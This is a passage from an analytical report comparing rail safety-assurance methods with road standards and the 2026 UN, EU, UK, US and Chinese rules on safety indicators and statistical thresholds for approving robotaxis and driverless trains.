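Their other example is more worrying, because even ten million hours of Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked on all 116 missions, so its developers reused it in Ariane 5 and cut back on testing. The new rocket had much greater horizontal acceleration than any Ariane 4, which crashed both the main and the backup computers on its first flight in 1996.

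According to Schäbe and Braband, a service record is good evidence only if the environment is representative of the intended use, the units are similar, and someone records every failure and all the time in use. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a robotaxi release that drives 32 million miles in eight weeks accumulates 1.28 million hours, more than the rail rule requires. But it has not been in service for two years, and a larger fleet cannot make up for that. Eight weeks in summer also include no snow and hardly any school buses. Recording every failure is difficult too, because the car's logs omit the pedestrians it never detected.

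Schäbe and Braband use a model that gives software a failure rate. This is compatible with EN 50129, despite the apparent contradiction, because nobody can calculate that rate from the design, and at SIL 4 it would take too long to measure.

### Signals passed at danger

The best-known leading indicator in rail is the signal passed at danger (SPAD), when a train passes a red signal without permission. According to *Managing SPADs*, only a small percentage of SPADs end in a serious accident, because other protections often stop the train or keep its path clear. Investigators study SPADs to find weaknesses in those protections before they cause an accident.

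A count of signals passed at danger (SPADs) has the same exposure problem as a count of school-bus passings. A SPAD can happen only when a train approaches a red signal, and the industry used to estimate how often that happens by surveying drivers. *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data* uses records of train movements instead. Of 94 million approaches, 5% ended with the train stopped at a red signal, and the share varied widely between signals. If trains meet red on half of their approaches to one signal, it has ten times as many opportunities for a SPAD as the average signal with the same traffic, so two SPADs there may be less worrying than one at a signal that is almost always green.

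Britain's rail safety organisation, RSSB, combines many such indicators into one score with its Precursor Indicator Model. RSSB's *Tracking tends in train accident risk using an interactive dashboard* explains that it first developed the model about two decades ago because collisions and derailments are rare. The model has 60 precursors, and RSSB updates 44 of them from the industry's incident database, according to RSSB's *Network Rail and risk groups use PIM to track train accident risk*. The model weights them by risk, and RSSB's *An Overview of The Precursor Indicator Model* says that analysts calibrate the result against a separate model of risk across the whole network.

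Suppose a signal passed at danger (SPAD) leads to 0.0002 deaths on average and a broken rail to 0.0005 (both weights are invented). A year with 300 SPADs and 100 broken rails scores 0.06 + 0.05, or 0.11 expected deaths. If SPADs rise to 450 the next year and broken rails stay at 100, the score rises about 27% to 0.14, even if no train has crashed.

The weighted score is more informative than 60 separate counts because a large rise in a harmless precursor barely changes it. It also avoids most of the false alarms that come from testing 60 thresholds at once. But the score is accurate only if the weights are. If a new type of train brakes poorly on wet rails, its SPADs become more dangerous, and the score will not reflect this until analysts change the weight. Weights are easier to keep accurate on a railway, where most of the equipment stays in service for years, than in a fleet whose driving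 software changes every eight weeks.

None of this helps much to get a new product approved. RSSB describes the model as a way to track trends and find areas that may need more management attention. Its score covers drivers, track, trains and signals together, so it gives little information about any one product. For risk assessments and for justifying safety decisions, RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis* points to the network-wide risk model instead. The methods in the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which the Commission had not adopted, also assess railway operators rather than equipment. In rail, a service record supports approval mainly through the proven-in-use route, whose conditions are much stricter than those for a trend in precursors.

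### Obstacle detection on driverless trains

A driver on an open line also watches for people, vehicles and fallen trees on the track. Traditional automation cannot do this, so driverless trains on such lines would need trained networks, and the rail standards give little guidance on these. In its table of techniques for software architecture, CENELEC marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "Not Recommended" at all four integrity levels, though developers may use them if they document their reasons and the assessor agrees. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a draft amendment listed for publication in April 2027, adds guidance on AI but no new requirements, and it points developers towards uses that are not safety-critical. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways do not currently use AI for tasks that require a high integrity level, such as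 detecting obstacles.

The German research project safe.trAIn is trying to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train. A 2023 paper from the project, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, describes safety assurance for driverless trains on open lines as "still unsolved in general". It proposes that engineers repeat verification and safety assessment as they develop and update the trained functions.

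*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies a more detailed method to one component, a network that marks each pixel in a camera image as track or not track. Engineers list the known ways trained networks go wrong. They turn each concern into a goal, then into requirements they can verify, and collect evidence that the network meets them. For example, if they worry that the training data contain too little snow, they might require the network to find 98% of the track pixels in 1,000 snowy images.

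This resembles the way rail already treats software, with a list of known causes of failure and a method for controlling each one. It has a similar weakness, because the list may be incomplete and satisfying every requirement does not establish a failure rate. An SPI on the percentage of track detected could also be satisfied while a network misses the part where an obstacle matters most. Track half a kilometre ahead fills only a few pixels, so the network could miss it and still find 98% of the track in every image.

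*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) attempts to calculate a hazard rate for driverless freight trains. The system has three independent modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines their results. Statistical tests estimate how often the detectors fail, and a probabilistic model of the whole system then gives a hazard rate to compare with the tolerable rate. The analysis applies only up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

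An invented example shows how much such a design can gain. Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once per 10,000 hours and the target is one failure per 10 million hours. The system may then miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the train brakes whenever any one of three independent modules reports an obstacle, each module could miss 1 in 10, and about 30 tests of each module without a miss would demonstrate that rate. But suppose 1 obstacle in 500 appears in fog so thick that all three modules miss it. The system then misses at least 2 in 1,000, twice the allowed rate, and the 30 tests would probably not have included such fog.

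Testing the whole system avoids assuming independence, but the system must detect 3,000 varied obstacles without a miss. Encountering that many in normal service would take 30 million hours, so engineers have to stage or simulate nearly all of them. The evidence then depends on how well the staged and simulated obstacles represent real ones, as it does for cars.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), also by Braband and Schäbe, proposes that a trained model's errors should use up part of the allowance for random dangerous failures. In the paper's example, if the hardware took a fifth of the allowance, the detector could miss at most 1 obstacle in 1,250. This would set a numerical target for trained software, which the rail standards do not do for ordinary software. The proposal is sensible in one respect, since engineers can sample a detector's errors far more easily than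 the rare faults of a signalling program. But misses that recur in fog are also systematic failures under the regulation's definition, and on a foggy line they may already use up the whole allowance.

### What carries over to roads

Most of rail's safety argument does not depend on perception. A train cannot leave its track, and signalling keeps other trains out of the section ahead. A signalling computer that detects a fault can usually make the system safe by stopping the trains. A car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind, so the comparison that made two ordinary computers so reliable is much less useful for a driving system.

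Trains also depend less on obstacle detection because they take so long to stop. A train braking at 0.5 m/s² needs about 1.1 kilometres to stop from 120 km/h, so it will hit many obstacles however good its sensors are. Railways therefore rely heavily on keeping people and vehicles off the track. Cities cannot keep them off the streets, so a robotaxi's detector has to handle far more encounters in far more varied conditions.

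Rail engineers also work with few types of vehicle and change their software slowly. Even so, CENELEC mentions a conflict between urgent security updates and the requirement to test, validate and approve safety-related software before any update. Robotaxi companies face that conflict with every release.

Some of rail's method does transfer to road vehicles. Companies can use the same calculations to set thresholds for a car's braking hardware, power supply and redundant computers, then check them against fleet data. They can also copy the rail practice of recording the conditions on which a safety case depends, such as how quickly remote staff must respond to a query from a car, and use SPIs to test whether those conditions hold. The regulation requires that minor changes in assumptions not produce significantly different safety requirements, which would be a good test for road thresholds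 too. The conservative calculation after one death would fail this test, because changing an unobservable floor nearly halves the required miles.

Rail's treatment of software is the hardest part of its approach to transfer to a learned controller in a road vehicle. Rail can do without a software failure rate because it has a list of methods that assessors trust, and trained networks are not on that list. An independent assessor hired by a road company would have no approved combination of techniques to check the controller against. The company therefore has to rely much more on measured failure rates than rail does, and its software changes much faster.

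## What road standards and regulators ask of indicators

Rail assessors can check software against a list of methods they trust. The nearest equivalents for cars are three ISO standards, none of which gives a number that would be enough to certify a learned controller.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. As *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains, engineers analyse the hazards, set safety goals and rate each goal with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The rating depends partly on whether the driver could still prevent an accident, which is impossible if the car is empty. At ASIL D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes development methods instead of a failure rate, as rail standards do. It does set a threshold for service records. A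 company can reuse an unchanged ASIL D component after about 1.2 billion hours without a safety-related incident, which is enough to rule out more than one incident per billion hours with 70% confidence. At 25 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles, and no release of driving software will stay in use long enough to cover that distance.

ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses people in fog. Engineers set an acceptance criterion, which is the risk they will tolerate, and derive a validation target, which is the amount of testing needed to show the system meets it. Suppose a company accepts one injury per 50 million miles from needless hard braking, and 1 in 100 such events injures someone. The limit is then one event per 500,000 miles, and the validation target is 1.5 million miles without an event. After release, the limit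 could also serve as an SPI threshold. The company chooses the criterion, so the standard sets no value for a regulator to enforce.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Engineers derive requirements for a trained component from those for the whole vehicle, justify the training and test data, assemble an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component in service. This is a good framework for attaching an SPI to a network, but it sets no universal miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so a limit such as 1 in 10,000 still has to come from the company's own analysis.

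### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. They are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country in the 1998 agreement decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of a regulation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

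Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected the process to take about one month.

The central requirement of the UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems is qualitative. A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley concludes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. This was a deliberate choice, and in March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum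 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The session report is in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

An older UN rule shows what a pass/fail criterion looks like. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, according to *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026). When another vehicle cuts in visibly enough, the car must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision is longer than:

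*closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds*

At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the limit is about 0.8 seconds, and an inspector can check compliance on a test track. But the formula covers only one manoeuvre on one type of road. Nobody has written such formulas for everything that happens on a city street, so the new rules give manufacturers four broad duties instead.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system from development until the vehicles leave service, with regular internal and external audits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group whose comments to NHTSA quote the draft clause by clause, objects that regulating a company's procedures "does not itself establish a safety performance floor". The objection is correct, because an auditor can confirm that a company has SPIs, thresholds and deadlines for responding to violations even if the thresholds are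 far too lenient.

The draft requires the manufacturer to submit a safety case, meaning claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance notes that the draft doesn't say how many scenarios are sufficient. That number can be calculated statistically only after someone chooses an acceptable failure rate, which the draft also leaves open. The draft requires an independent review but doesn't specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. Consumer Reports (2026) wants any American version to include outside assessment, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

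Manufacturers must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are trustworthy. The Alliance complains that the draft covers even the qualifications of individual simulation staff but sets no benchmark for sufficient validation. One possible benchmark is the limit that Zhao and colleagues set on the difference between near-miss rates in the simulator and on the road. Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests.

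Consumer Reports describes three levels of in-service reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. An annex sets thresholds for what counts, which the Alliance says include an injury that needs "medical attention" and damage that leads to a "tow away". The Alliance considers these too broad, because someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and a minor sensor fault can make an automated car undriveable.

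These thresholds determine when a single event must be reported, whereas an SPI threshold limits how often events may happen. A company could report every critical occurrence on time without knowing how many would be too many. Turning the reports into an SPI requires the number of miles driven and a limit on the event rate. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA to require the mileage, since "crash counts alone cannot support an informed evaluation".

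The draft also contains two absolute requirements, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that it "shall comply with traffic rules". As SPIs, they have a threshold of zero, so a single event violates them and no amount of driving can show that they are met. The Alliance wants to replace them with a standard of unreasonable risk. That is reasonable for collisions, because any large fleet will eventually cause one. A zero threshold can still trigger an investigation, as it would have for the flooded road in April.

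### Adding indicators to the UN rules

SPIs have entered the UN framework mainly through its guidance. A companion document that explains the regulatory text and gives examples is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Material that experts compiled for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, treats SPIs as a way to monitor safety after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to list industry documents on driving metrics as further reading. Such guidance helps a company choose an SPI but does not oblige anyone to act when an SPI crosses its threshold.

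The European Commission proposed going further in October 2026. Its candidate amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would add leading SPIs to the monitoring rules and define the classes of occurrence by objective, measurable criteria. They would also set crash-severity thresholds for every vehicle category, based on delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. The most important change would explicitly feed monitoring results into corrective action and reviews of a vehicle's approval, so that violating a threshold would have regulatory consequences. The amendments were still proposals when the group met that month to plan its next phase of work.

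A delta-V threshold would remove many trivial reports, such as the 43% of Waymo's recent collisions in which the speed changed by less than one mile per hour. But a pedestrian weighs so little that hitting one can change a car's speed just as little, even in a serious crash. If a 2,200 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 25 miles per hour, the car slows by only about 0.9 miles per hour. A severity threshold therefore needs a separate rule for people outside vehicles. NHTSA's reporting order in the United States has one, which covers any crash in which a vulnerable road user is struck.

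The Commission also presented a study of leading indicators that used SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time-to-collision scored 0.832.

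A score of 0.883 is good for telling two recordings apart, but it still means many false alarms when crashes are rare. If the measurements for crashes and for normal driving form bell curves of equal width, a limit that catches 80% of crashes also flags about 20% of normal driving. In 100,000 stretches of driving with one crash among them, it would flag about 20,000. The study is also of human drivers. Using following distance as an SPI requires evidence that a fleet with more short following distances will have more crashes, which is harder to show than separating crashes from normal driving.

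Some of the thresholds may need redrafting before they are used. Britain has listed flaws in the new rules, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and some undefined units and calculations. If two companies interpret a definition differently, their counts can't be compared with each other or meaningfully judged against a common limit.

In regulatory discussions of learned controllers, Japan noted that end-to-end systems make it harder to reproduce behaviour and to find the cause of an accident, and proposed identifying the issues before considering specific requirements. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through a management system that covers data, model development and change control, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One aim is to avoid re-approving every model update. That would be practical for a company with a new release every eight weeks, but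 it would make the company's own tests and SPIs the main defence against a bad update. If a release drives only 32 million miles, the company can detect a doubled rate of minor crashes but not a doubled death rate.

### Where governments have set numbers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest to setting an official threshold. The 2022 text suggests an overall acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. This is about 2.7 times stricter than the American human rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the figure cannot serve as an approval test, but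 it can guide the design and later serve as a threshold for the fleet.

The EU rules also compare the system with a competently and carefully driven vehicle, which is harder to put into numbers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors record their opinions of how well people drive. Covering the variety of scenarios and driving cultures in Europe would take much more work.

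Britain has chosen a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act sets no crash rate. The government called for evidence on the statement in 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

In its advice on monitoring, TRL expects different operating domains to need different safety targets, and warns that early fleets will drive too little for a direct comparison with conventional vehicles. For example, 50 cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 1.8 million miles in a year. At the American rate, human drivers would injure about 1.4 people over that distance, so even a year without an injury could not show that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

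The United States has the strongest legal reason to want a numerical threshold, because federal vehicle standards must be objective and manufacturers certify their own compliance. Yet the Alliance quotes NHTSA as admitting in January 2025 that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist". NHTSA has begun a multi-year research project to modernise its standards, and *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency's rulemaking in early 2026 as mostly regulatory relief for manufacturers.

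A "vision test" might suit the American system better than a crash rate. In a survey by Consumer Reports, 59% of adults strongly supported requiring automated cars to show that they can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. A regulator could turn this into an objective test that allows, for example, no more than 1 failure to yield in 1,000 varied pedestrian encounters. Demonstrating that rate would take 3,000 encounters without a failure. The test would have to measure what the car does, because an end-to-end network may have no output that means "pedestrian detected". It would also need new encounters each time so that developers couldn't train on the test.

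According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rule built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Under one of these, if a car asks a person to take over and the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state and must be able to change lanes to do so. An inspector can test this requirement directly, but passing the test does not establish a crash rate.

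### Ten times safer, and never worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that campaigns against traffic deaths, proposes a fixed safety standard for automated vehicles called the "Gain & Guard Rule". Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, describes the rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. An automated vehicle would have to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers on average across all the operational design domains where it runs, and at least as safe as they are in each domain. The long-term goal is for automated vehicles to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

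Conner does not specify which crashes should count, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The table tests the tenfold bar on Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, except for deaths, which use the national human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Measure | Miles without an event needed to show a tenfold reduction | Waymo's record against its human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.9 million | 5.6 times fewer, so it fails |
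| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 18.6 million | 5.5 times fewer, so it fails |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 140 million | 19 times fewer, but the data rule out only less than a 7.5-fold reduction |
| Deaths | 2.75 billion | Too few miles to tell |

Conner cites Waymo's claim to be roughly eight to 12 times safer as early evidence that the bar is achievable. The largest fleet does not meet the bar on injury crashes, which are common enough to measure well. It probably does on serious crashes, but to prove it, the fleet would have to reach about 363 million miles without a fourth one. To prove it for deaths, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would have to go over 13 years without one. A fleet exactly ten times safer than human drivers would have a 5% chance of doing so.

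The "never worse" part is easier to show in one domain than in many. Suppose a regulator divides a fleet's driving by five cities, day and night, dry and wet roads, and two road types, which makes 40 domains. If the fleet is 5.6 times safer than human drivers in each, then after two million miles in a domain it has an 85% chance of showing with 95% confidence that its injury rate there is below the human rate. But its chance of passing in all 40 is only about 1 in 800. With four million miles in each, the chance of passing in all 40 rises to 93%. If the rarest domain accounts for 0.5% of the fleet's driving, the fleet must drive 800 million miles in total to collect four million there, which would take nearly four years and span about 25 software releases.

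The rule could therefore certify very little about a new release. It also doesn't cover behaviour that rarely ends in a crash. For that, Families for Safe Streets separately proposes escalating penalties, up to suspension, when repeated violations such as passing stopped school buses reach defined thresholds, whether or not anyone was hurt. A regulator could check violations against those thresholds within weeks, as the citations in Austin showed, if somebody counts them.

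### The case for rules about outcomes

Conner argues for a fixed bar because the average human driver is a poor standard, given that human drivers kill about 40,000 Americans a year. An outcome limit also applies to any design, which is especially useful for learned controllers because regulators do not have to understand what happens inside a network. A company with an unsafe car can pass an audit of its procedures, but it cannot keep its injury rate low for long if injuries are counted honestly. The Alliance also favours requirements that set the result and leave the method to manufacturers, although it wants scenario-based metrics and opposes the comparison with a careful driver until someone can measure it.

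The main objection to outcome thresholds is that outcomes arrive late. People have to be hurt before an injury rate can breach a threshold, and a company with no fleet has no outcomes to report. An outcome threshold is therefore better suited to deciding whether a fleet may grow than whether its first cars may drive. Families for Safe Streets already proposes stages, beginning with simulation and controlled driving, although full-scale deployment would have to wait for the whole rule.

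A regulator could approve a fleet in stages. Under Kalra and Paddock's optimistic assumption that cars drive day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars cover four million miles in about ten weeks. If the cars are several times safer than human drivers, that is enough to show that they are no worse on injury crashes. The regulator could require this result before allowing 1,000 cars, which would cover 52 million miles in about three months. A fleet 20 times safer than human drivers would then have an 80% chance of showing that it is at least ten times safer. Simulation, track tests and the safety case would still have to justify the first 100 cars.
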